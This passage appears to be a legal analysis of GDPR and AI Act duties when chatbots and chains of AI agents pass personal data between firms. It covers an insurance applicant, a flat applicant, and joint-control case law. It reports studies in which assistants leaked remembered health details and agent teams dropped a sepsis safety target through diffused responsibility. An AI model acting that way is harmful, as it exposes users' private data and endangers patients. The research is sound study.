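If the rating falls under Article 22 GDPR, X can contest it under Article 22(3). She can also seek an explanation under Article 86 of the AI Act. KC and colleagues point out that both routes would trace the rating to words she submitted herself. The insurer could truthfully explain that the follow-ups and the career break had raised her rating. To argue that it should ignore them, X would probably have to say what the follow-ups were for, and so reveal the diagnosis she was entitled to withhold.

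Italian law offers a way to do this with some protection. According to DLA Piper, once a customer submits a certificate showing that she qualifies, the insurer has 30 days to delete what it holds about her past cancer. But X would first have to realise that the hints had affected her rating.

She might also have trouble finding out what information the chatbot held about her. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) tested five commercial assistants with invented users. On average, direct questions recovered 21 percentage points more of the users' personal details than appeared in the memory lists users could see.

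### How realistic the chatbot's part is

There is good evidence for the first step. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) analysed 179,057 ChatGPT conversations donated by 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. About 21 per cent contained personal health data, and ChatGPT had created more than 95 per cent of its memory entries without an explicit request. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) found health information in the ChatGPT memory of 35 per cent of participants.

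The evidence for the second step comes from artificial tests. Jarin and colleagues let Google's Gemini send emails, and it passed remembered details, including some about health, to outside recipients at a rate of 31.9 per cent. However, they used content crafted to draw the details out, which an ordinary insurance form would not contain.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied a situation closer to X's in *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* They built 288 cases in which a sensitive fact could be inferred only by combining several conversations. For example, a user might mention an appointment date in one conversation and a booking code in another, while a third contains a directory entry showing that the code stands for a counselling programme. The researchers then gave a small open model an everyday task that did not require the fact, and told it not to volunteer private information.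 In 5.9 to 13.9 per cent of cases, depending on the memory system, the model still stated the complete fact in at least two of three attempts.

X's chatbot only hinted at her illness, which can happen more easily than stating it. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) found that facts about users' memories can be inferred from routine outputs. None of these studies followed a draft to an insurer or tested how underwriting software responds to such hints. They make the second step plausible, but how often the whole chain occurs is unknown.

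They also make it harder for an operator to say it could not have anticipated the problem. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) explains that CIMemories, a set of tests from 2025, counts medical history in a loan application as a violation. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) reports that leading models of the time had violation rates of up to 69 per cent. An operator that knows of such results could reasonably include the risk in its DPIA without knowing anything about a particular insurer.

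### Did the chatbot's draft already break the law?

If one of the three steps was unlawful, the case fails the paper's first condition. The second step is the most obvious candidate because it may breach purpose limitation. Under Article 5(1)(b) GDPR, controllers must collect data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and may not process them further in a way incompatible with those purposes. X spoke about her fears to get support, and the chatbot used what she said to fill in a form.

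KC and colleagues reply that the operator's declared purpose was personalised assistance, which covers both. On their reading, the GDPR does not require a controller to tie its purposes to the context in which someone shared information.

This reply seems too generous to the operator, because it would let any company avoid purpose limitation by choosing a broad enough label. In a 2013 opinion, the Article 29 Working Party said that a purpose such as "improving users' experience" is usually too vague. *Regulating AI Agents* also reads the GDPR's principles as requiring that data be used in ways that fit the context in which it was collected and people's reasonable expectations. Article 6(4) lists that context among the factors for deciding whether a new purpose is compatible with the original one. But this test applies only if there is a new purpose, and that depends largely on how narrowly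 a court defines the original purpose.

The rules on sensitive data may be a bigger problem for the operator. It would probably need X's explicit consent to process her health data, and Article 9 requires that consent to be for specified purposes. Switching on a general memory feature may not count as consent to using a cancer survivor's worries in an insurance form.

In *Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (February 2026), the Spanish supervisory authority, the AEPD, wants controllers to separate an agent's memory between processing activities so that, for example, a password given for one purpose is not available for another. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) interprets this as a requirement. The AEPD was writing mainly for organisations that use agents in their own work, and here too the result depends on how a processing activity is defined. An operator that treats all of X's conversations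 as a single activity could fully separate memory between its activities and still produce the same draft.

### Data protection by design

Article 25 GDPR requires controllers to build data protection into their systems, taking account of the available technology, the cost and the risks. KC and colleagues recommend that chatbots record the context of each note and check whether a later use suits it. They warn that a memory that retrieves notes based only on their relevance to the topic creates a structural risk of incompatible reuse. If a better design is available at reasonable cost, an operator that doesn't use it may be in breach of Article 25, which would again make the second step unlawful.

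OpenAI's experience suggests that separation is feasible but unpopular. In January 2026 the company announced a separate health space in ChatGPT, whose memories would "never flow back" into other chats, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026). The space was not available in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK at launch. In July OpenAI launched a new version in the United States without the strict separation. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that people with access to the space had held more than 70 per cent of their health conversations outside it.

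ChatGPT now asks by default before it uses connected medical records, but a worry like X's, typed into an ordinary chat, would not trigger that prompt. OpenAI's *Health Privacy Notice* (2026) confirms that health conversations can create memories that personalise later chats if the user has memory switched on.

OpenAI's reasons for the change have some merit. People want a chatbot to remember a food allergy when it suggests a restaurant, so completely separating health information from everything else would make it less useful. A narrower measure would be for the chatbot to check for health information when it drafts something for an insurer, employer or lender. It could tell X that the draft mentions hospital visits and ask whether she wants to keep them in. This check seems cheap enough to implement that Article 25 would require it, though no court has said so.

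### Did the insurer break the ban?

The third step could also be unlawful. Il Sole 24 Ore reports that, under the Italian rules, insurers may not collect information about past cancers covered by the law or use it to set terms or assess risk. It is less clear whether the ban covers indirect signs such as hospital follow-ups. If it doesn't, the insurer has defeated the ban's purpose without breaking it.

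If it does, KC and colleagues accept that the insurer may have broken the law, but say that it did so unknowingly and that only someone who reconstructed the whole chain would find out. This saves the argument by weakening its first condition from "each step is lawful" to "each step looks lawful to someone who reviews it alone". X's case may well fail the strict version, because of either the draft or the rating. The weaker version is enough for the point about impact assessments, since an assessment prevents harm only if the company notices the problem.

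Even the weaker version is open to challenge, because the insurer could discover the problem without reconstructing anything. OpenAI says more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT health-related questions every week, so an insurer can expect some applicants to use chatbots to fill in forms too. X could also have written the same clumsy hints herself, and the software would have reacted the same way. The insurer could therefore test whether phrases like "regular hospital follow-ups" raise the ratings of cancer survivors whom the law protects, without knowing which applicants used a chatbot. The EDPB's draft DPIA form has a place for such a finding.

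The insurer could then stop scoring free-text answers, or tell applicants on the form what they may leave out. Italian insurers already have to explain the right in a pre-contractual document for many products, according to CMS. No filter would be perfect, though, because hospital follow-ups can also point to heart disease or diabetes, which an insurer may be allowed to consider. The insurer cannot tell whether a follow-up is for one of these conditions or for a protected cancer without asking the question that the law is meant to spare people.

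### The applicant who submitted the form

Both companies could argue that X is responsible because she read the draft and sent it. To get compensation under Article 82 GDPR, she must show an infringement, damage and a causal link between them. If all three steps were lawful, she could not show an infringement, so her claim would fail regardless of who caused the damage.

Her own conduct matters if the draft did breach the GDPR and she sues the operator. In *Brillen Rottler GmbH & Co. KG v TC* (2026), the Court of Justice held that people get no compensation if their own conduct was the determining cause of the damage. A man had subscribed to an optician's newsletter, asked for access to his data shortly afterwards and demanded compensation when the optician refused. The optician accused him of doing this systematically to obtain money. The Court said the causal link breaks if someone submits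 data to artificially create the conditions for a claim.

X had no such aim. She wanted insurance, and relied on a tool the operator offered for this kind of help. Still, Taylor Wessing's *Targeted delineation of the right of access* (2026) notes that the Court drew on general liability case law, and describes the broken causal link as a central defence for controllers. An operator could try to extend that defence to cases where a user approved the draft. The argument would be stronger if X had noticed the hints and sent them anyway, or if the chatbot had warned her. If she failed to see what "health-related" would mean to an underwriter, it is hard to call her conduct the determining cause.

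The argument is even weaker if the insurer is banned from using the information. According to DLA Piper, Italian insurers may not use protected cancer information even if they already have it. If the hints count as such information, the ban applies even though X supplied them herself.

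## AI agents that act for different organisations

In the insurance example, the applicant herself gave the insurer information from the chatbot. AI agents, which plan and take actions through other systems with little human direction, can pass information to one another directly. A person may give one instruction and never see the messages the agents exchange to carry it out.

A bank that uses credit scores usually chooses an agency, signs a contract and connects the two systems before the first applicant arrives. An AI agent can choose a service for a single request, select the data to send, and switch to another service if the first fails. The organisation that runs the agent may therefore have to write its DPIA before anyone knows which other organisations will take part.

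### How agents reach one another

Two technical standards make these exchanges easier. *Autonomous AI Agents and the GDPR* (2026), by the law firm Freshfields, explains that the Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects AI applications to outside tools and data sources, while Agent-to-Agent (A2A) governs how agents find one another, exchange messages and coordinate tasks. For example, an agent might use MCP to look something up in a database and A2A to ask another company's agent to do a job.

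Both standards add points at which systems can access, share or change personal data. In Freshfields' example, an employee asks an agent to reschedule all client meetings affected by a new travel policy. The agent opens calendars, searches several systems and writes to people outside the organisation, without a human deciding on any individual step.

### Nora applies for a flat

Suppose Nora is looking for a flat and uses an AI assistant run by a technology company. The landlord is a company with several hundred flats. It has its own AI agent, as do the letting agency and the screening firms the agency can query. The letting agency also uses an identity service.

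In January the letting agency wrote a DPIA for its agent. The DPIA covers one identity service and one screening firm, which scores applicants from 0 to 100 on how reliably they are likely to pay. Nora applies in June:

1. Her assistant sends the letting agency's agent her income, her payslips and a copy of her passport.
2. The agency's agent forwards the documents to the identity service. The service returns "unconfirmed", because the passport shows Nora's birth name and the payslips show her married name.
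3. The usual screening firm is offline, so the agency's agent finds another in an online directory and sends it Nora's details and the identity result. The new firm's agent calculates a score of 85, deducts 10 points for the unconfirmed identity and returns 75.
4. The agency's agent passes the score and the identity result to the landlord's agent, which deducts another 10 points for the unconfirmed identity.
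5. Nora ends up with 65 points. The landlord's agent invites the best five of 60 applicants to a viewing, and the fifth has 70.

The landlord's deduction was reasonable because the usual screening firm ignores identity checks. The new firm's deduction was also reasonable, because most of its customers make none themselves. Nora missed out on a viewing because both deductions were applied on a day when one service was offline. With the usual firm, she would have had 75 points and got the viewing.

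### What each organisation owes Nora

Nora has no duties under the GDPR, because it does not apply to what private people do for purely personal purposes. The companies do have duties, although some of their roles are open to argument.

| Organisation | Likely role | Notice owed to Nora | Does Article 22 apply? | What its DPIA could have foreseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant's operator | Controller for what the assistant remembers and how it uses it | Article 13 | Probably not, because it decides nothing about the tenancy | The assistant will send documents to unfamiliar agents |
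| Letting agency | Controller, unless it only follows the landlord's instructions | Article 13 for the application; Article 14 for the score and identity result | Only if its agent rejects applicants itself | Its usual suppliers, and that one might fail |
| Identity service | Processor if it only checks documents for the agency; controller if it also keeps them for its own purposes | None of its own as processor; Article 14 as controller | Possibly, if a failed check excludes people | People who change their names will fail the check |
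| New screening firm | Controller | Article 14 | Yes, if the landlord "draws strongly" on the score | Some customers will make their own identity deduction |
| Landlord | Controller | Article 14 | Probably, for applicants whom no person considers | Its deduction depends on what the score includes |

Several of these duties are difficult to perform as quickly as software acts. The new screening firm returns Nora's score seconds after it first receives her data. Because Article 14 requires the firm to notify her no later than when it first discloses her data, it would have to do so within those seconds, unless an exemption applies.

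It is also unclear whether a notice counts as reaching Nora if only her assistant receives it. The letting agency could argue that she chose the assistant to handle her applications, much as she might have hired a relocation agent. But the assistant may file the notice without showing it to her, or shorten it so much that its meaning is lost, and Article 12 requires information that the data subject can easily access and understand. It would be safer for the agency to send the notice to Nora as well, and for the assistant's operator to show her any notices the assistant receives.

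Consent raises a similar problem. One exception in Article 22(2) allows a solely automated decision if the person explicitly consents, so a landlord might ask applicants for that consent. If Nora's assistant ticks the consent box because the form requires it, she has hardly given explicit consent herself.

Article 22 can apply to the landlord's ranking even if an employee meets the five people invited and chooses the tenant, because the software alone has excluded the other 55 applicants. It applies to those 55 if missing a viewing affects them significantly enough, which is more plausible where flats are scarce. The landlord would probably also struggle to show that it needed full automation to enter into a contract, since an employee could look through 60 applications.

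### What the Spanish and UK regulators expect

According to Pliauškaitė in *Notes from the IAPP Europe*, the Spanish supervisory authority published its guidelines on agents on 18 February 2026, a month after the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) published a shorter text. Both regulators hold that an organisation remains responsible for what its agent does.

The AEPD's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026) treats an agent as a means of processing, like any other software. To work out who is responsible, a controller should imagine an office assistant or an outside travel agency doing the same job, and then consider what the technology adds. This comparison is a useful start. If an employee of the letting agency had telephoned a new screening firm, the agency would clearly have disclosed Nora's data to another organisation.

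The AEPD then assigns roles according to how data move. A service that receives personal data to carry out part of the controller's task is a processor. If the agent obtains personal data from another organisation's records, both organisations are normally controllers. In Nora's case, one exchange can involve both kinds of data flow, because the identity service receives her passport to perform a check for the agency but may also compare it with its own list of suspected forgeries. The agency would need to know how the service works to determine the service's role, and an agent that finds a service in a directory has little time to learn this.

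If an agent adds unplanned recipients, the AEPD expects the controller to tell data subjects who those recipients are. The letting agency could do this by having its AI agent tell Nora the new screening firm's name before sending the firm her data. This would cause a short delay but let her object or offer a different proof of reliability.

The guidelines also include a security rule of thumb, the "rule of 2", which says that an agent should not combine untrusted input, access to sensitive information and automatic actions without human supervision. The letting agency's agent combines all three, since it reads messages from unknown assistants, holds passports and payslips, and sends those documents on. Under the rule, a person should at least approve the transfer to a new firm.

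The AEPD considers that agents do not always require a DPIA, but that a controller adding an agent to processing it has already assessed should review the assessment. It acknowledges that advance testing is less reliable for agents, because a small variation such as a delayed reply can change the whole sequence of actions. It is less clear whether each new counterparty calls for another review. Article 35(11) requires a review at least when the risk changes, but a letting agency can't rewrite its DPIA every time its AI agent has to replace a supplier that is offline. A more workable approach would be to assess the agent's freedom to choose suppliers. The DPIA would then specify which kinds of firm the agent may use, what the agency must know about them first, and what happens when none is available.

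Much of the Spanish guidance assumes that one organisation can set up the whole system. According to the AEPD, a system of several agents always needs an orchestration layer, which assigns roles, sets limits and resolves conflicts. In Nora's application, no one does this for the whole system. The guidance also excludes the domestic use of agents, so it does not cover Nora's side of the exchange.

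The ICO's *Data protection and privacy risks* gives the example of a lettings company whose agent assesses a potential tenant using incorrect information. Today such a system may draw only on sources the company has approved, but a future one could make inferences from a vast number of datasets, making the original error hard to find and correct. The ICO also expects that exchanges between agents that no human can see will make it harder to understand where and how information is processed.

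The ICO's fullest discussion of systems interacting across several organisations is in its discussion of data protection officers. It expects this interaction to amplify problems of accountability, accuracy and security, and accepts that these problems could remain even after every organisation has done its best to build in data protection. This matters because the duties the ICO lists still fall on each organisation separately. They include a DPIA where the risk is high, privacy information for the people concerned, and measures that let them use their rights. The ICO applies UK law, which now permits more automated decisions than the EU's GDPR, but this difference does not affect its description of the problem.

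More recent work by EU regulators covers other parts of the subject. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), which the board adopted for consultation on 7 July, concern collecting data to train models, but they confirm that when several organisations take part, their roles depend on the individual case. Europa Press' *AEPD insta a no dar autorizaciones permanentes a agentes de IA* (2026) reports that in October the AEPD advised people like Nora to set clear limits for agents, avoid permanent authorisations and review what agents have stored.

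The Irish Data Protection Commission says in its *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026), dated 4 December, that it has been in contact with several global technology companies about agents. The Commission is the lead authority for these companies, so this contact could affect the operator of Nora's assistant, but probably not the letting agency or the landlord.

### Who can control the whole exchange

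Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, offer a way to describe what the regulators' advice leaves open. They wrote the report at Australia's Gradient Institute for the country's industry department, and they distinguish three settings by how much common control exists:

- under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent;
- under federated governance, several organisations use a shared environment with agreed rules;
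- in open environments, agents meet through public infrastructure with no central authority.

In their view, an organisation can fix fewer of the problems itself with each step from the first setting to the third. In an open environment, it increasingly depends on public infrastructure and collective action. For some risks, they find that no existing body can act.

Nora's application belongs mostly to the third setting, because her assistant and the new screening firm arrived through the open internet. It would be closer to the second if a rental platform admitted only agents that followed its rules. The platform could then require a list of the factors behind every score, which would have exposed the double deduction.

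According to *Regulating AI Agents*, the EU's AI Act tacitly rests on three assumptions: a system has clear boundaries when it goes into use, its risks stay fairly stable, and each participant has a well-defined role. All three hold less well for agents. The article describes a "many hands problem", in which responsibility is so fragmented that requiring each company to disclose information to the next does not solve the problem. The argument applies reasonably well to DPIAs, which the article also regards as designed for stable operations.

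*AI Agents Under EU Law* identifies transparency across chains of actions by several parties as a challenge specific to agents. It recommends that a company providing an agent start with an exhaustive inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people affected. Compiling one would have made the letting agency consider what happens when a supplier fails. But the inventory can only be exhaustive if the agent is restricted to what it lists. If the agent can search a directory, the agency can list the directory but not every firm that will be added to it later.

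Even a complete inventory would not show who was responsible for Nora's result. Neither deduction alone would have excluded her, and both companies could defend theirs, since the letting agency passed on accurate information and the identity service correctly reported that two names differed. A court might still hold the landlord responsible, because it made the selection and could have asked what the score included. That seems the most natural answer under Article 22, but a court could reach it only if someone discovered the double deduction.

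### Experiments with interacting agents

Nora's case is invented, but Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested in *Worse Together* whether agents that work well alone produce worse results together. They ran 77 simulated scenarios in which several people's requests competed for something limited, such as appointments or a budget. They compared a single agent that served everyone with a team in which each person had their own agent. They used up to five models and normally ran each scenario 20 times per arrangement.

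The simulation most like Nora's case modelled a fully booked clinic. To fit in an urgent patient, an agent had to move a routine appointment and rebook the person it displaced. A run counted as a success for the urgent patient only if both people got a suitable appointment. In half the scenarios the patient gave all the urgent facts in one call, and in the other half the facts arrived over two to five calls. Each team had 17 to 52 agents, which could message one another.

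| Model | Facts in one call: single agent | Facts in one call: team | Facts scattered: single agent | Facts scattered: team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 83.3% | 71.1% | 84.6% | 70.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.7% | 85.2% | 59.6% | 44.8% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 96.8% | 92.8% | 92.6% | 56.9% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 89.9% | 89.6% | 70.2% | 44.9% |
| Qwen3.8-max | 92.1% | 82.5% | 76.3% | 67.9% |

The teams did worse with every model, and for three of the five models the gap was much larger when the facts were scattered. The facts in Nora's case were also scattered, because only the screening firm knew what its score included and only the landlord knew about its own deduction.

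More information would not always have helped. In 57 per cent of the cases where a team of agents running Opus 5 failed a patient whose facts were scattered, the agent responsible for the patient already had all the facts when it took its last action. It often booked the patient for a later day instead of moving a routine appointment.

In another simulation, personal assistants placed a group order or booked a trip, and one user made a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. In almost every run that ended in an order, someone had sent the request to the agent that placed it. But the message had reached that agent's working context in only 47 to 67 per cent of runs, depending on the model, because the agent could act before reading it. When the agent acted without reading the message, the final order was much less likely to respect the request.

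The researchers then reran failed cases with a technical block that stopped an agent from ordering until it had read its messages. Opus 5 agents respected the request in 73.1 per cent of these reruns, compared with 45.5 per cent of reruns without the block. In the clinic, clear instructions raised the Opus 5 teams' success rate across all scenarios from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent, above the single agent's 84.3 per cent.

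These remedies worked because the researchers could change the platform or instruct every agent. No company in Nora's case can do either. The single agent may not suit the rental market either, because one organisation would have to hold every applicant's documents and every landlord's criteria. This would be hard to reconcile with the GDPR's principle that controllers should process no more data than they need.

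*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied agents with a shared goal. One task was to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost at or below 1,000 dollars per patient. Meeting both targets was impossible with the data provided, and the researchers wanted to see which one the agents would sacrifice. They compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, and ran each arrangement about 30 times per model.

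With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases that the team's software caught was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's software. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 but about 1 point with Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A company therefore can't use a model's behaviour in a team on one task to predict its behaviour in a team on another task.

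Diffusion of responsibility was the main explanation for the gap between single agents and teams in the sepsis task. Agents that each worked on one part were less likely to test the finished software, notice the harm or try to fix it. These differences accounted for 84 per cent of the gap in that task, but much less of the gap in the news task.

Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help. The most dependable remedy was a written safety specification combined with a safety lead who could change any part of the software. The specification alone helped only modestly and inconsistently, and did not make agents test the software as a whole more often. The specification is the closest thing in the experiment to a DPIA, because the manager wrote it before dividing up the work. If the comparison holds, a document describing the risks of a chain will help less on its own than when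 someone also has authority over the chain.

That comparison needs caution because all the agents in the sepsis task worked for the same imaginary employer and ran on Anthropic's models. Paliskara and colleagues gave agents different users, but those agents had no contracts, legal duties or staff a patient could complain to. Both groups also designed their scenarios to create conflict, so the results do not show how often deployed agents harm people. Neither study measured discrimination or misuse of personal data.

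They do show that the arrangement of agents can change the outcome when the model and the task stay the same. A letting agency that tests its agent alone for a DPIA could therefore get a misleadingly good result. It should at least test the agent with its usual suppliers' agents, including cases where one of them fails or answers late.

### If every company limited and logged its own agent

A defender of the existing rules could reply that the letting agency was careless. The AEPD recommends a list of approved services, limits on what each task may access, human approval for high-impact actions, and detailed logs. If the agency had followed this advice, its agent would have waited for the usual screening firm or asked an employee, and Nora would have got her viewing. On this view, the GDPR already requires enough, because Articles 25 and 35 oblige a controller to build in such limits and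 assess the remaining risks.

This reply is persuasive in many cases, because an approved list makes an open-ended exchange more like a fixed scoring chain again. Suppose the agency's agent could choose among ten identity services and ten screening firms, and served landlords who used ten different ranking agents between them, giving 1,000 possible combinations. If the agency approved one identity service and two screening firms, 20 combinations would remain, and the agency could realistically test all of them.

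But the agency cannot reduce the number further without turning landlords away. An approved screening firm might also start using a new supplier or change what its score includes. Nora could then suffer the same double deduction even if the agency's agent dealt only with firms on its list. A contract requiring the firm to announce such changes would help, provided the agency tells every landlord about them.

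Logs are supposed to reveal the problems that limits don't prevent. In Nora's case, each company could keep a complete and accurate log of its own part.

| Whose log | What it contains about Nora | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant's operator | Application sent; no invitation received | Everything in between |
| Identity service | Names differ; "unconfirmed" returned | How anyone used the result |
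| Letting agency | Usual firm offline; identity result sent to the new firm; 75 and "unconfirmed" sent to the landlord | Both deductions |
| New screening firm | 85, minus 10 for identity; 75 returned | The landlord's deduction |
| Landlord | 75 and "unconfirmed" received; minus 10; twelfth place | The screening firm's deduction |

The letting agency has the most log entries but still cannot see the error. Someone would have to compare the screening firm's log with the landlord's to notice that both companies subtracted 10 points for the same reason. Nora could try this by sending access requests to each company in turn, if she learned that the new firm existed. A supervisory authority could order both companies to hand over their logs, but nothing in either log looks like a reason to investigate.

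Matching the logs could also be difficult, because the companies may give Nora different reference numbers and delete entries at different times. The AEPD suggests that controllers replace users' identities with one-time tokens, set expiry dates for logs, and prevent individual components such as language models from storing the content of requests. These measures make matching harder, but they are sensible because detailed logs can themselves be used for surveillance. A combined log of Nora's application would contain her passport check, income, score and rank, and she might reasonably not want anyone to have it.

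Even if one company discovers a mistake, the next applicant may not benefit. Suppose the new screening firm later notices that a customer has been deducting points twice. Article 33 of the GDPR only requires reports of security breaches that lead to the loss, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of data, so the firm would not have to report the double deduction under that article. Other landlords could keep making the same mistake, and the regulator might never hear of it.

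The companies could avoid much of this without pooling their logs. The screening firm's agent could return the score with a short note saying that it already includes a deduction for unconfirmed identity, and the landlord's agent could check for such notes. A common reference number, valid for one application and deleted soon afterwards, would let an investigator match the log entries if Nora complained. Neither measure requires anyone to hold her whole file. But the companies would have to agree on the note's format and the reference number in advance, and if they decide jointly how to process applicants' data, they may become joint controllers.

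## Fashion ID and IAB Europe: when organisations become joint controllers

Nora's application for a flat passed through several companies, each of which answered only for its own processing. If the law treated them as joint controllers, they would have to divide their duties in an arrangement under Article 26, and Nora could bring her requests to any of them. Companies can become joint controllers without meaning to, because the test is whether they actually influence the purposes and means of the processing, whatever their contracts call them.

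The Court of Justice developed this test in cases about social media and online advertising. It set a low threshold for becoming a joint controller, but limited how much of a data processing chain a joint controller is responsible for.

### A fan page and a "Like" button

*Wirtschaftsakademie* (C-210/16), decided in June 2018, concerned a German education company that ran a Facebook page. Facebook used cookies to collect data about the page's visitors and gave the company statistics about them. The Court held that the company was a joint controller with Facebook, and that joint controllers need not all have access to the data. *Roles and responsibilities of data controllers and data processors* (Belleflamme, 2025) attributes the result to the company's influence and interest, since it set parameters for the processing and benefited from the statistics.

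A month later, the Court held that the Jehovah's Witnesses community was a joint controller, with its members, of the personal data they collected while preaching door to door, because the community had organised and coordinated the preaching. The community did not need to have access to the data or to have given written instructions to be a joint controller.

The CJEU's *Fashion ID* (2019) concerned a German online clothes shop that had put Facebook's "Like" button on its website. When someone visited the site, their browser sent Facebook their computer's IP address and technical data about the browser, even if they had no Facebook account and never clicked the button. A consumer association sued the shop for passing on visitors' data without their consent and without telling them. The shop replied that it could not influence what the browser sent or what Facebook did with it.

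The CJEU divided the processing into phases. It found that the shop and Facebook jointly determined the means of collecting and transmitting the data, because Facebook supplied the button and the shop embedded it, knowing that it collected data. Without the button, Facebook would not have received the data. The two companies had different but complementary purposes. The shop wanted publicity for its goods, and Facebook wanted data for its own commercial use.

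The shop was not a controller for what Facebook did with the data afterwards, because it decided neither why nor how Facebook did it. The Court said that an organisation is likewise not a controller for operations "that precede or are subsequent in the overall chain of processing" if it determines neither their purposes nor their means.

This also limited the shop's duties. It had to inform visitors about the collection and transmission of their data. Where the law required consent, the shop had to obtain it before the data was sent, because the visit to its website triggered the transfer. Neither duty covered Facebook's later processing. If the companies relied on legitimate interests instead of consent, each needed a legitimate interest of its own.

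The Düsseldorf judges who referred the case feared that a duty to inform visitors would in practice ban embedded content, because website operators do not know what outside suppliers do with the data. Arthur Cox's *The Perils of Plug-ins for Website Operators* raises the same difficulty. Limiting the duty to one phase solves most of the problem, but perhaps not all of it. The Court treated Facebook's commercial use of the data as Facebook's return for the publicity, so a shop that honestly explains why it sends the data would probably have to mention that use.

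### The rules behind the consent pop-ups

*Fashion ID* concerned an online retailer that embedded Facebook's Like button on its website. The IAB Europe case was about whether an association that writes rules for an industry can also be a joint controller.

IAB Europe is a Belgian association whose members include publishers and advertising companies. Many websites sell advertising space through real-time bidding, in which software auctions the space while the page loads and companies bid according to the visitor's profile. Because the companies generally need the visitor's consent, IAB Europe wrote the Transparency and Consent Framework (TCF), a set of rules for recording people's choices and passing them on. When a visitor responds to a consent pop-up, software stores her choices in a code called the TC String. Companies in the auction receive the code so they know what she has agreed to.

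The Belgian supervisory authority fined IAB Europe 250,000 euros in February 2022. IAB Europe appealed, arguing that it could not be a controller because it had no access to the data. The Brussels judges referred the question to the Court of Justice.

In *IAB Europe v Gegevensbeschermingsautoriteit* (2024), the CJEU held that an association can be a joint controller without direct access to its members' data. To be one, it must influence the processing for its own purposes, and so determine the purposes and means together with its members. IAB Europe set binding, detailed rules on how members should store and share consent data, and it could suspend members that broke them. It wanted to promote the sale of online advertising.

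However, the CJEU added that IAB Europe's role as joint controller does not automatically extend to later processing for targeted advertising. The Brussels judges therefore had to check whether it also influenced the auctions.

The Brussels Court of Appeal (2025) held on 14 May 2025 that IAB Europe was jointly responsible, with the websites, the suppliers of the pop-ups and the advertising companies, for storing people's choices in the TC String. It found no evidence that IAB Europe was also a controller for processing entirely within OpenRTB, the technical protocol for the auctions. The complainants had limited their case to the TCF, and the authority's own inspectors had said that IAB Europe was not a controller for the auctions. The finding about OpenRTB may therefore reflect how the parties argued the case as much as IAB Europe's real influence.

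The Market Court annulled the Belgian Data Protection Authority's original decision because of procedural errors, but made its own findings and confirmed the fine, according to the authority's *The Market Court rules in the IAB Europe case* (2025). The ruling covers version 2.0 of the TCF, not version 2.2, which IAB Europe introduced in May 2023.

IAB Europe had extensive duties even though it was a joint controller only for the signals. It needed its own legal basis, and had none. It also had to inform the people concerned and could not leave this to the websites. IAB Europe argued that the GDPR did not require it to supervise other joint controllers, but the Brussels Court of Appeal held that a contract with them was not enough. IAB Europe checked the pop-up software once, in advance, but did not validate individual strings, so an advertising company could falsify someone's consent.

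### Decisions that converge

The EDPB's *Guidelines 07/2020* (2021), on controllers and processors, turn the case law into a general test. Organisations can become joint controllers by taking a common decision, as the bank and the furniture chain did when they designed their pay-later scheme. They can also become joint controllers by separately taking "converging decisions".

Decisions converge if they complement each other, are necessary for the processing, and have a tangible impact on its purposes and means. An important criterion is whether the processing would be impossible without both organisations' participation, in the sense that their activities are inseparable. The clothes shop and Facebook fit this description, although they had no common plan. Facebook designed the button, the shop chose to embed it, and the transfer needed both decisions.

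According to the EDPB, organisations can be joint controllers if their purposes are closely linked or complementary, even if they are not the same. A benefit to both sides is only an indication of joint control, because almost every business deal benefits both sides. A company that is merely paid for a service and pursues no purpose of its own with the data is a processor. Using the same infrastructure doesn't necessarily make organisations joint controllers if each one's processing is separable and could take place without the other's intervention. The five employers with the same screening software would therefore probably not be joint controllers with one another.

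The inseparability criterion depends heavily on how one describes the processing. A landlord's activity looks separable from a screening firm's if it is described as ranking applicants, which the landlord can do without that firm, but not if it is described as ranking them by that firm's score. The guidelines call for a check at both the "micro-level", where steps may look unconnected, and the "macro-level", where the same steps may form one set of operations with a joint purpose. The guidelines don't specify how closely connected the steps must be, which leaves regulators considerable discretion.

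Bristows' *Controllers, processors and everyone in between* reads the test as very broad. The law firm thinks it leaves very little scope for "co-controllers", an unofficial label that organisations often use. That may overstate the effect, because under the guidelines, separate controllers can also carry out successive steps in a chain.

### What joint control gives the person affected

Article 26 requires joint controllers to make an arrangement that reflects their actual roles. The arrangement can name a single contact point and specify what each controller contributes to a shared DPIA.

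Organisations can be joint controllers without a formal arrangement, because the role depends on the facts. The Court of Justice held this in a 2023 case that Belleflamme describes, in which Lithuania's public health centre had commissioned a company to build a Covid-19 app. In the IAB Europe case, the Brussels Court of Appeal found no arrangement between the organisations involved, and inferred from this and from their size that they shared responsibility equally. An organisation that wants a smaller share therefore has good reason to put the division of responsibility in writing.

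Article 26(3) lets the person affected exercise her rights against each joint controller, even if their arrangement says that only one will answer requests. For someone like Clara, who had to write to four companies in turn to trace a wrong entry, this could save months. But a joint controller can only hand over what it has or can get from the others, so the arrangement would have to require them to cooperate.

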